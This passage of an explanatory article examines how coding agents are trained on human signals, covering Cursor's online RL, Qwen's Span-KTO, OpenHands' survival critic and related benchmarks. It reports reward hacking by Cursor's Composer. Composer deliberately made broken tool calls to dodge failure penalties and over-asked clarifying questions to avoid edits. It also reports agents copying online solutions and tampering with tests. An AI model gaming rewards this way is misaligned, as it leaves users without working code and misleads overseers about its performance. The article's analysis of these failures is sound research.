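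Somebody also has to choose the follow-up change. In the code-search problem, a design that accommodates many languages helps because later requests add more languages. If the next request had been for faster searches in Python, the same design might have made the work harder. An agent trained on follow-up changes could learn to prepare for extensions that nobody will request, which maintainers also tend to dislike.

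### What people choose to tidy

Developers also refactor code, improving it without adding functionality. The changes they choose to make show what they thought was wrong with it. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) collected 100 large refactorings from open-source projects, each changing 92 files on average, and tested whether agents could carry them out and whether agents would choose to make them.

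For each task, a language model wrote about 81 rules describing code patterns that should disappear or appear. The researchers kept only rules that correctly distinguished the human "before" and "after" versions, then removed those that required arbitrary details such as exact names. An agent's alignment score is the share of rules it satisfies, or zero if it breaks the project's tests.

GPT-5.2 scored 69.6% with detailed instructions, which averaged 1,921 characters, and 7.9% with only a phrase of about 38 characters naming the area to improve. Writing a plan first raised the lower score to 15.1%. The score reached 20.6% when the model wrote several plans and a judge who knew the human solution picked the closest one. No other agent did better in any of these settings.

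So the agent could make most of the changes people had made, but it rarely chose to make them. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a short phrase leaves many reasonable options and only one counts towards the score. A score of 100% is therefore not a realistic target, and Thillen and colleagues have no figure for how often a second developer would choose the same refactoring. But some misses were plainly poor work. Agents fixed a typo in a class name and ignored the wider problem, or added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements.

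Thillen and colleagues suggest using the benchmark as a preference signal in training. This reward would reflect more human judgement than a complexity score, because it is based on what developers did to a particular project. But it would penalise equally good alternatives, as would a reward for resembling the merged patch.

### Code that only agents can follow

Even a perfect measure of how easily agents extend code might not measure how well people understand it. An agent can read thousands of lines in seconds and find all twelve copies of a function with one search, while a person might miss a copy and introduce a bug. Long, repetitive code therefore probably causes more trouble for people than for agents, and a reward based on agents' success would penalise it too lightly.

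Training could widen that difference. If the same model writes the code and later extends it, it may settle on habits that help only itself. The long trains of thought that Cursor's model left in code comments might have been useful notes for another agent, but a person would have had to read past them. Using a different or weaker model for the follow-up change would make such habits less useful, though that model still wouldn't read code the way a person does.

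However, readability for people and readability for agents are probably related. Language models learned to program largely from code that people wrote for one another, so clear names and familiar structure should help both. Duplicated code can lead agents into mistakes too, and in *SlopCodeBench* the average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, although later stages may have been harder. Only trials in which people modify the code can show how closely the two kinds of readability agree, and any agreement found with today's agents might not last if training rewards one kind and ignores the other.

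A maintainer can also misunderstand code that is as clear to them as it is to an agent. Suppose the shop with the invoice problem asks for the new rounding rule to cover refunds too. An agent knows the rule, finds the right line and makes the change at the first attempt, so the original patch gets full marks for being easy to extend. But the maintainer who merged that patch would still wrongly say that 0.125 rounds to 0.13.

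## Users' reactions as the reward: Cursor and Qwen

A company whose coding tool has many users can collect human judgements without hiring reviewers. Users keep or delete an edit, complain about it, or ask for the next feature, and a trainer can turn each reaction into a reward. Users react in the course of their own work, whereas maintainers would need hundreds of paid hours to review every patch in one training update. Cursor trains on its current users' reactions and updates its model several times a day. The Qwen team trained on a fixed collection of past conversations with engineers.

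SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed its coding app Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor had already published the training methods described here.

### Accepting a suggested line

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit as they type. The editor shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people accept.

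Bad suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their method with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

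Showing a suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The average reward is -0.15 at a 10% chance and 0.35 at 60%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because training has already changed the behaviour that users reacted to in older versions. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

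If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The gain came mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. That helps a programmer who is trying to concentrate, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

Acceptance is fairly informative for a model like Tab because the suggestion is short and the programmer often knows what they were about to type, so they can compare the two at a glance. Someone who asks an agent for a whole feature may have no particular code in mind to compare with the agent's code.

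### A new version every five hours

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a loop with five steps:

1. Cursor releases the current version of Composer to users.
2. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
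3. Cursor calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs the updated model through a set of regression tests, which check that the model has not become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole loop takes about five hours. Even with fresh data the reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions.

The regression tests include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and which covers code quality as well as correctness. A version that pleases users but writes much worse code could therefore fail these tests. Jackson and colleagues say only that they look for significant regressions. If they compare each version only with the previous one, declines too small to notice could add up over several releases a day.

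Cursor uses real people because it finds that simulating a user is much harder than simulating a computer, and a simulated user adds modelling error. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) does simulate users, based on records of real coding conversations. They make the training conversations more realistic but don't judge the code, and the agent's reward still comes from tests.

Jackson and colleagues don't publish the formula that turns a reaction into a reward. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model. The Keep Rate, a form of code survival, is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next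 feature as a strong sign of success and pasting an error report as a reliable sign of failure.

Cursor tested the trained version of Composer 1.5 on users who had let the editor choose their model. These are the company's own figures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time to respond) | −10.3% |

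Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, starting values or error margins. If the changes are relative and users had been keeping 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. Faster responses may explain some of the fall in complaints, since people who wait less may complain less about the same code. The measures also resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they may mainly show that training increased the reactions it rewards. A separate measure, such as the number of bugs users later found in the code, would be better evidence of improvement.

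### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned to exploit Cursor's reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, which an agent makes to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a call was too badly written to run. Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward for failing.

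Training could encourage behaviour it had discarded, probably because the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to one. Suppose that on a very hard task the model makes a valid call 95% of the time and a broken one 5% of the time. The valid attempts usually fail, so training makes them less likely. If it halves their weight and leaves the broken calls' weight unchanged, the broken calls' share rises from 5% to about 10% without any reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

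In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never discouraged it from asking more questions. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share, but did not describe the change.

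Tab's reward has the same structure, with zero for showing nothing and a negative reward for a rejected suggestion. This is useful for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But when someone asks an agent to fix a bug and it responds with another question, the bug is still not fixed.

Penalizing every question would be a poor fix. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, found that agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users pushed back against the agent's output in nearly half. Agents might avoid some of those corrections by asking more often. A good reward has to distinguish questions that prevent mistakes from those that postpone the work, and that distinction depends on what the user meant.

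### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since each stage between the user and the reward can have a fault. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because users trying to get something done will object, whereas cheating in a simulation just raises the score. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it must improve the model, and each attempt to cheat reveals a fault to fix.

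This is true of some kinds of cheating. In Qwen's test-based training, agents found finished solutions online and interfered with the tests. A real user's unfinished feature usually has no published solution to copy. If a library's developers have already fixed the bug, the user will probably be happy for the agent to copy their fix. If an agent disables a failing test, the user is left with software that still fails.

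But the argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and Composer's two exploits worked because it did not. Users may well have found the broken calls and repeated questions annoying, but the reward did not reflect this because Cursor had discarded the relevant examples or counted only the edits. Cursor found the excessive questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, which a trainer could also do in a simulation.

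Users also have to notice the problem. A user who tries the new feature but never opens the file has no reason to complain about a security hole, a duplicated function, or a function split up to improve a complexity score.

Users also have to notice a problem in time for their reaction to affect the training update. Cursor says users typically react within an hour of an edit, which suits its five-hour training loop. A fault that appears next month, or a design that makes the code difficult to change two years later, comes too late to affect that update. Training on real users' reactions therefore makes it harder for the model to cheat in ways that soon inconvenience them, but gives little protection against code that works today and is hard to maintain.

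### Half a million rounds of conversation

*The Verification Horizon* describes a slower alternative. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations in which senior software engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. The conversations contain 535,737 rounds, each consisting of one message from the engineer and the assistant's full response. Half of the conversations ended within three rounds and 90% within eight.

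A language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, read each conversation and labelled the engineers' reactions. It had to cite words from the message as evidence and choose "neutral" when the signal was ambiguous. It also recorded separately whether the engineer's judgement was fair. These examples come from the team's instructions to the model and from its labelled data:

| What the engineer does | Label |
|---|---|
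| Says that it works this time | Positive |
| Asks for a new field in the data structure the assistant wrote | Positive |
| Asks for another feature without mentioning the last one | Neutral |
| Asks what a field in the assistant's output means | Neutral |
| Pastes an error from running the assistant's code | Negative |
| Asks why the assistant ignored a method written for this purpose | Negative |

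Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. When the assistant does well, users usually just ask for the next thing.

At Cursor, Heule and Katz count moving on as a strong sign of success, while the Qwen team's instructions are to label it neutral because there may be no evidence that the engineer looked at the work. Cursor's rule wouldn't make all of Qwen's neutral messages positive, since many only supply information or change a requirement, but it could greatly increase the 3.5% counted as positive. Most reactions are ambiguous in this way, so what a model learns from users depends heavily on how the trainer classifies them.

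The team offers two checks on the labels, both based on the same model's judgements. The model labelled engineers' reactions negative in 60.8% of rounds in failed conversations and 7.6% of rounds in successful ones, and it rated 98.9% of the engineers' judgements as fair. Because the model also decided which conversations had failed, these figures mostly show that it was consistent. The team reports no comparison with labels written by people. It also counts 79,105 negative reactions as both fair and high-confidence, but its percentages imply only about 67,000 high-confidence negative reactions, fair or not.

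### Three ways to train on the labels

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce the assistant's past responses token by token. SFT doesn't use the labels, so the model learns to imitate rejected work as much as approved work.

Reweighted SFT gives each token a weight according to the engineer's reaction: 1.2 for positive, 1.0 for neutral and 0.8 for negative. The results depended strongly on the negative weight:

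| Weight on rejected responses | Average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1.0 (ordinary SFT) | 41.8% |

Discarding the rejected responses hurt performance, presumably because much of the work in them was sound. An agent may find the right file, read it and run the right command before writing a faulty fix. But at a weight of 0.8, the model still learns to imitate the faulty fix, only a little less strongly.

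The third method, Span-KTO, can push the model away from a rejected response. It adapts KTO, an existing method that learns from separate good and bad examples. This suits Qwen's data, which yielded only 9,253 pairs of a rejected response and an accepted correction. Each span $S$ is the assistant's response to one request. Training first measures how much more or less likely the span has become:

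$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to token $y_t$, given everything before it, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. If nothing has changed, $r$ is zero. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$\ell(S) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if the reaction was positive} \\[4pt] -\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,(r(S) - z)\big) & \text{if it was negative} \end{cases}$$

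where $z$ is a running average of $r$ over recent spans, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly preferences count, and $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ weight the positive and negative cases. Neutral responses get ordinary SFT.

For a rejected response of 500 tokens, with $z = 0$, $\lambda_l = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the value that worked best, $r$ starts at 0 and the loss at −0.5. If training makes each token about 18% less likely, $r$ falls to −100 and the loss improves to −0.73. If training makes the response more likely and $r$ rises to +100, the loss worsens to −0.27. The gradient shrinks as $r$ moves far from the average, so training does little more to lower the probability of a response that has already become much less likely.

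### What the training improved

Span-KTO scored highest on all five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | SFT | Span-KTO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 59.8% | 5.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | about 37.8% | 45.6% | 7.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | about 33% | 38.2% | about 5 |
| Aone-bench (internal software tasks) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 13.3 |
| OctoBench (following instructions in a repository) | 62.3% | 67.4% | 5.1 |

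The SFT scores marked "about" are calculated from the gains and averages that the team reports. Reweighted SFT reached 55.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 67.0% on OctoBench, so the simple weights produced nearly all the improvement on OctoBench.

Aone-bench is internal to the company, and so are the engineers whose conversations supplied the training data, so the model may have become better at this company's work in particular. Familiarity with the conversations alone can't explain the 13.3 points, because the SFT model trained on them too. The labels made the difference, but they could have taught either general skill or the company's preferences.

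The gains also depended on careful tuning. With $\beta$ at 0.02 instead of 0.01, Span-KTO's average over the three SWE-bench benchmarks fell from 47.8% to 43.8%, slightly below reweighted SFT at its best setting. The team compared these settings on the same benchmarks it used for the main results, which probably makes the best setting look better than it is.

None of the five benchmarks measures whether people found the code easier to read or would have merged it. The team did have an AI judge score the agents' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified. On tasks the agent failed to solve, Span-KTO scored 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication. An agent that reports clearly what it couldn't do is more useful to the person who takes over, but no person judged whether these reports were clear.

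Training on old conversations has one advantage over Cursor's loop. The model never interacts with the engineers during training, so it can't discover new ways to provoke a good reaction or avoid a bad one. But it also gets no reaction to anything new it does. The Qwen team lists learning from live feedback as future work, and would then face the problems Cursor has already had.

### What a reaction reveals

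Some of the negative reactions contain little human judgement. Execution errors account for 56.6% of all negative reactions, including messages where an engineer ran the code and pasted the resulting error. A computer could have produced the same information, but the engineer contributed by trying the code in a real setting where nobody had written a test.

Others contain the sort of judgement a maintainer makes. One engineer objected to a database design and wanted the data partitioned by time range. Another asked why the assistant had bypassed a method written for that purpose, a fault that neither tests nor a general code analyser can detect. Qwen's labels have no category for maintainability, so the complaint about the method was labelled "overaction", which means doing more than the user asked.

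Training uses little of what these engineers said. Span-KTO receives only a label marking the reaction as negative, and makes the whole response less likely. It doesn't receive the explanation that a suitable method already existed, though over many examples the model may learn what such responses have in common.

Approval is harder to interpret than complaint. A user may keep an agent's code for at least four reasons:

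- The code is right, and the user has checked it.
- The code looks right, and the user has missed a fault.
- The user has seen a fault, but fixing it is more trouble than leaving it.
- Nobody has read the code.

If the reward depends on whether the code stays, it is the same in all four cases. A simple model shows how this can mislead training. Suppose users keep every correct edit, and let $q$ be the share of edits that are correct and $d$ the share of wrong edits that users remove. The share they keep is then

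$$K = 1 - (1-q)\,d$$

With invented starting values, an agent can raise $K$ by the same amount in two very different ways:

| | Correct edits | Wrong edits that users remove | Edits kept | Edits that are wrong and kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| The code improves | 84% | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| The faults become harder to notice | 80% | 40% | 92% | 12% |

Both changes raise the share of edits kept by 2.2%, close to the 2.28% that Cursor reported, and both would probably reduce complaints. The two published measures therefore couldn't show whether Composer had learned to hide its faults, though this isn't evidence that it did. Experiments have examined whether training on people's approval teaches models to hide their faults.

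Users also sometimes delete good code, for instance because their plans have changed. These deletions are more like random noise in the reward, so large batches help average them out, but larger batches don't correct for faults that users consistently miss.

Qwen's instructions cover mistaken approval. In one example, the assistant writes a function that calls itself and never stops. The engineer looks only at the function's first line, says it looks fine and moves on. The correct labels are "positive" for the reaction and "unreasonable" for the judgement, with a warning against using such a case as a good example. But the labelling model can apply this rule only if it detects the bug, and it works from a shortened record with most of the tool output removed. If neither the engineer nor the model notices a subtle fault, the model treats the approval as reasonable.

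Users seem to have less time to read each change. According to usage figures from Cursor, the median size of a pull request more than doubled during 2026. Among the heaviest users, 86.6% had started a conversation with one agent while another was running, compared with 25.2% of users in the band just above the median. These figures don't measure reading directly, but someone supervising several agents, each producing larger changes, probably leaves more code in place without reading it closely.

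Users' reactions occasionally show that they didn't understand something. One engineer told Qwen's assistant that they hadn't understood its previous analysis, and the reaction was labelled negative, under "communication". That category, which also includes complaints about formatting, makes up 2.1% of negative reactions, or about 0.4% of all reactions after the opening request. If an engineer only asks what a field means, the label is neutral because the question isn't a criticism of the assistant.

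If the maintainer of the invoice software asked the agent what an amount of 0.125 now becomes, Qwen's rule would label the question neutral, although it shows that the maintainer merged a change without understanding it. If the maintainer never asked and went on to the next feature, Cursor's rule would count the fix as a success. *SWE-chat* found that people most commonly wanted an agent to help them understand existing code, ahead of writing code. Coding conversations may therefore contain many signs of what people do and don't understand, but these labels are designed to measure whether users are satisfied.

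### Will longer tasks give clearer feedback?

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They predict that feedback will become rarer but "crisper", because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

Rarer feedback is a problem for a loop that already needs large batches. If users go from reacting every 15 minutes to every four hours, each agent provides one-sixteenth as many reactions. Running more agents at once could make up some of the difference. Otherwise Cursor would have to update less often or train on reactions to older versions, and it says older data makes training harder. Cursor also hopes to tailor Composer to individual organisations, which could bring their coding conventions into the reward. However, a single organisation supplies far fewer reactions than Cursor's whole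 user base.

The prediction of clearer feedback is partly plausible, because a user can say more confidently whether a finished feature works than whether one edit was a good step towards it. But complete results are often mixed. Qwen's labelling model classed 57.8% of whole conversations as partial successes, 32.6% as full successes and 8.6% as failures. Many tasks also end without a definite decision. In Cursor's figures for cloud agents, about a third of single-turn conversations led to a pull request, and 67% of those pull requests merged, so about 22% of the conversations ended in a merge. Of conversations with 12 or more turns, at least 47% did. For the rest, a trainer has to guess what the user thought from other behaviour. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes signals from real use as noisy, delayed and sparse. Longer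 tasks would make them more delayed and more sparse.

A clear verdict on the result, like a test reward, doesn't show which step went wrong, and a long attempt may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor therefore also gives the model written hints about particular moments in the attempt, as its engineer Lee Robinson explained in a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). After a failed tool call, for example, the hint might list the available tools, and training then favours what the model would have done if it had seen that list. A hint can locate an error much more precisely than a user's verdict can, but it comes from Cursor's training system, and the user may never have known about the error.

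Longer tasks may also change what users judge. A user can read three changed lines before replying, but one who returns after four hours to a finished feature and 2,000 changed lines will probably try the feature first, and may not read the code if the feature works. That user's reaction could show very clearly whether the software works, but tell us less about the code than a reaction to a single edit does now.

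## A critic trained on what happened to the code: OpenHands

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent. Its developers have records of what many users asked for and what the agent did, but they can't trace what happened to most of the code. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues described a critic, a small model that reads the record of a piece of work and predicts whether the code will last. The critic learns from the few known outcomes and then scores work whose outcome is unknown, whereas Cursor turns users' reactions directly into rewards.

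### Outcomes are few and late

Wang and colleagues divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent declares the work finished. Only 9,750 segments (6%) have a label for whether the pull request merged, and 5,349 (4%) have one for code survival.

The merge label is crude because every segment that contributed to a pull request gets the same label. If the agent's first attempt was useless and the user had it try again, both attempts count as successes once the second is merged. The agent's work can count as a success even if the user threw it out and wrote the fix by hand before merging.

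Neither label is available until the project has dealt with the pull request, whereas a critic gives its prediction about a second after the agent finishes.

### Measuring survival

Code survival gives each segment its own label. Wang and colleagues calculate it from the commits in which the agent saved its edits:

$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final change}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines added or modified by } c}$$

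Here $C_s$ is the set of commits from segment $s$. Suppose a segment has two commits. The first adds 100 lines, of which 80 remain at the merge, and the second adds 50, of which 10 remain. The segment's survival is (80 + 10) / (100 + 50) = 0.6.

The measurement stops at the merge, whereas Cursor's Keep Rate checks the user's codebase at fixed intervals.

A line counts as surviving only if the final change contains the same text in the same file. If a colleague renames a variable that appears on 30 lines, all 30 count as lost, even though the design hasn't changed. Survival also falls when the agent rewrites its own code in a later segment, whether or not a person objected to the first version.

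### Twenty-four labels for every segment

A few thousand outcomes are not much to train on, so Wang and colleagues added labels that could be applied to every segment. Language models generated a list of features that separate good work from bad, and experts merged, split and redefined them until 24 remained. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests, adding features nobody requested, or duplicating something the project already had. Nine describe the user's next message, such as whether it asks the agent to undo its work. Two cover technical failures such as a network outage.

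OpenAI's o3 model then labelled the segments without seeing their outcomes. People shaped the criteria, but Wang and colleagues do not report checking o3's labels against human labels.

The critic starts as a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and learns to predict both the features and the outcome. Training corrects the feature predictions on every segment, and the outcome prediction only on segments whose outcome is known. The same underlying network makes all the predictions, so what it learns from 150,000 segments about recognising an untested change can also help it predict survival, which is known for about 4,300 segments.

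The outcomes are necessary because the features alone don't show which faults matter. The table gives the percentage-point difference in success rate between segments with and without each feature. On SWE-bench, success means passing the tests.

| Feature | SWE-bench | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent left the work incomplete | −21 | +1 |
| Agent tested too little | −21 | −1 |
| Agent misunderstood the request | −25 | −5 |
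| Agent looked too little at existing code | −15 | −4 |
| Agent added unrequested features | −2 | +4 |
| User asked to remove or undo the work | (no user) | −13 |

Segments with unrequested features did slightly better in real use, though a trainer who only counted faults would have penalised them. Users may have liked the extras or merged them without looking closely.

The features are necessary because a critic trained on survival alone learned patterns that did not carry over between models. When choosing among four attempts at a task, it beat random choice by 7.0 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random with Claude Opus 4.5. A critic trained on both survival and the features beat random choice with both models, by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus.

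### How well does it predict?

Wang and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, the critic ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6. Its AUC is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Critic trained on | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
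|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Critics trained only on benchmark attempts, where the label is a test result, predicted real outcomes no better than chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is a poor guide to whether code merges or survives. They may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence, because the same critic also failed on a benchmark. When it chose among eight attempts at SWE-bench issues, 45.6% of its choices passed, compared with 57.9% of random choices. The critic may have had too little data, since it learned from only 4,238 attempts. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could get worse at selection as the number of candidates grew.

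OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites the 0.69 and 0.58 in the bottom row as evidence that survival is a better training signal than merging. Without the features, the two scores are almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Each critic was also predicting its own outcome, so the comparison can't separate how useful a label is for training from how easy it is to predict. When both critics chose among SWE-bench attempts, the survival critic picked a passing attempt 73.8% of the time and the merge critic 72.1%, a difference of two or three issues out of 148.

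Survival still has the advantage of crediting each segment separately. Wang and colleagues also argue that a fraction captures partial success, but their best critic counted a segment as a success only if every line survived. The segment above with 0.6 was therefore a failure, and so was one that lost a single line out of a thousand. A critic trained to predict the fraction had an AUC of 0.51.

### Selection, early stopping and choosing training data

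Wang and colleagues tested three uses of the critic. For selection, they used it to choose one of eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue, four by each Claude model. Selection can help only when some attempts pass and others fail, which happened on 148 issues. On these, the critic's choices passed 73.8% of the time, 15.9 percentage points more than random choices. Over the whole benchmark, the gain was 4.6 points.

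Much of the 15.9-point gain may come from telling the two models apart. With four candidates from the mixed pool, the critic gained 14.8 points, compared with 3.9 or 2.6, depending on the model, when all four came from one model. A critic that merely favoured the stronger model's attempts would also show this pattern, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the sets of issues may differ. In reinforcement learning, all the attempts in a group come from the same model, so the smaller gains better indicate how much the critic would help there.

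In early stopping, the agent makes one attempt at a time and stops when the critic's score passes a threshold. This took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight and scored 17.7 points above random. The benchmark-trained critic also gained 12.9 points this way, even though it was worse than random at selection. The size of the gain is therefore weak evidence of how well a critic judges code.

The third use was choosing examples for fine-tuning. Each training set had 3,673 segments:

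| Training examples | Issues solved, of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 |
| Random | 231 |
| Chosen by the critic | 239 |
| All lines known to have survived | 252 |

An advantage of eight issues over random selection is small enough to be luck. Segments that had actually survived in full did better, so the real outcome contained information that the critic's prediction did not.

All three evaluations used SWE-bench, where an attempt succeeds if it passes the tests. The critic learned from what happened to people's code, but nobody has shown that the attempts it prefers are more likely to survive or be merged. OpenHands already offers the critic in its product, where a low score can make the agent revise its work automatically.

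Wang and colleagues propose using the critic as a reward for reinforcement learning but did not try this. Its precision and recall imply that it accepts about 87% of segments that survive in full and about 68% of those that do not. Rad and colleagues' $J$, the difference between the two rates, would be about 0.19. Training should therefore improve the agent, but slowly, and only as long as the critic stays accurate while the agent changes. Wang and colleagues warn that relying on the critic alone could lead to reward hacking, and recommend using it as one signal among many.

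### A critic inside reinforcement learning

Shum and colleagues, mostly from the Qwen team, did use a critic to train an agent. Their critic, SWE-RM, takes the whole record of an attempt and the final patch, and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the attempt solved the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". It doesn't run any tests when scoring.

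Shum and colleagues produced the labels behind that score by running each project's tests on about 100,000 usable attempts and marking each attempt as solved or unsolved. SWE-RM therefore predicts test results, and people's opinions of the code play no direct part.

In training, they added the critic's score $s$ to a reward based on tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes} \\ s & \text{if it fails} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \end{cases}$$

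An agent trained this way solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone. Like a rubric score, the combined reward can differ between two patches that both pass. But the critic was trained only to predict whether a patch passes, so it should be expected to score the more readable patch higher only if readable patches passed more often in its training data.

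Shum and colleagues also compared two critics that improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Selection depends only on which attempt gets the top score, whereas in reinforcement learning every attempt's score affects the update. The critic that made training collapse had an AUC 0.095 lower than the other's and was about three times worse calibrated. If a critic is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 solve the task.

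Accuracy and calibration worsened together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them caused the collapse. But it shows that OpenHands' selection results don't guarantee that its critic would work as a reward. An agent trained with another badly calibrated critic, which had learned from 5,000 attempts, solved 21.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.3% for an agent trained with tests alone. OpenHands had fewer than 5,000 survival labels, though its features may partly make up for the shortage.

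Newer critics still learn from tests. *SWE-Critix* (2026) rewards its critic for judgements that match unit-test results. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic alongside the agent, so that the critic keeps learning from the agent's current mistakes. This should help when the agent changes too fast for a fixed critic to keep up, but hidden tests still determine what counts as a mistake.

### Critics that score several qualities

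*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trains critics to score code on five qualities: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability together with maintainability. The training data contains more than 350,000 pairs of code samples, each with a preferred version.

Many of the pairs come from the commit history of public GitHub projects. If a developer changed one file to make it more readable, the new version is the preferred one. A program first searches for commits that seem to have one of the five aims, and several language models must then agree on the purpose. Other pairs come from programming contests, or from working code with bugs inserted by a model. The readability labels therefore depend partly on what developers chose to tidy, as in *CodeTaste*, but language models decided what each change was for.

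Paul and colleagues limited their benchmark to commits that belonged to merged pull requests and that nobody had reverted, which they treat as implicit human approval. The benchmark commits date from 2019 to January 2021 and the training commits are older, so almost all of this code predates coding agents. That protects the labels from any recent decline in code review, but the critic learns the habits of that period, and it learns general taste rather than one project's conventions.

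The table shows how often a critic with 8 billion parameters chose the preferred version, depending on its training pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Readability and maintainability only | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| All five qualities | 91.8% | 86.1% |

A critic trained only on correctness is poor at judging readability. A high score from SWE-RM or the others trained on test results is therefore little evidence that people could maintain the code. Training on all five qualities improved the judgement of both correctness and readability, so a trainer need not give up accuracy on correctness to get a score for readability.

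Paul and colleagues did not use their critics in reinforcement learning, but they tested them on pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered to mislead a judge. The largest critic chose the correct program 81% to 83% of the time. An agent in training could produce many such programs, and the critic would reward an incorrect one each time it chose wrongly.

### Lines that survive because nobody looked

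Survival has the same weakness as Cursor's share of edits kept: it measures quality only if someone would have removed the bad code. Suppose again that 80% of the agent's work is good and always survives, but that people review only a share $h$ of all segments and change half the bad ones they see. A bad segment then survives with probability $1 - 0.5h$:

| Segments reviewed | Bad segments that survive | All segments that survive | Surviving segments that are bad |
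|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 91% | 12% |
| 40% | 80% | 96% | 17% |
| 10% | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The agent's work is equally good in every row, but more of it survives as review declines. In the last row, good and bad segments all get the same label, so a critic can't learn anything from them.

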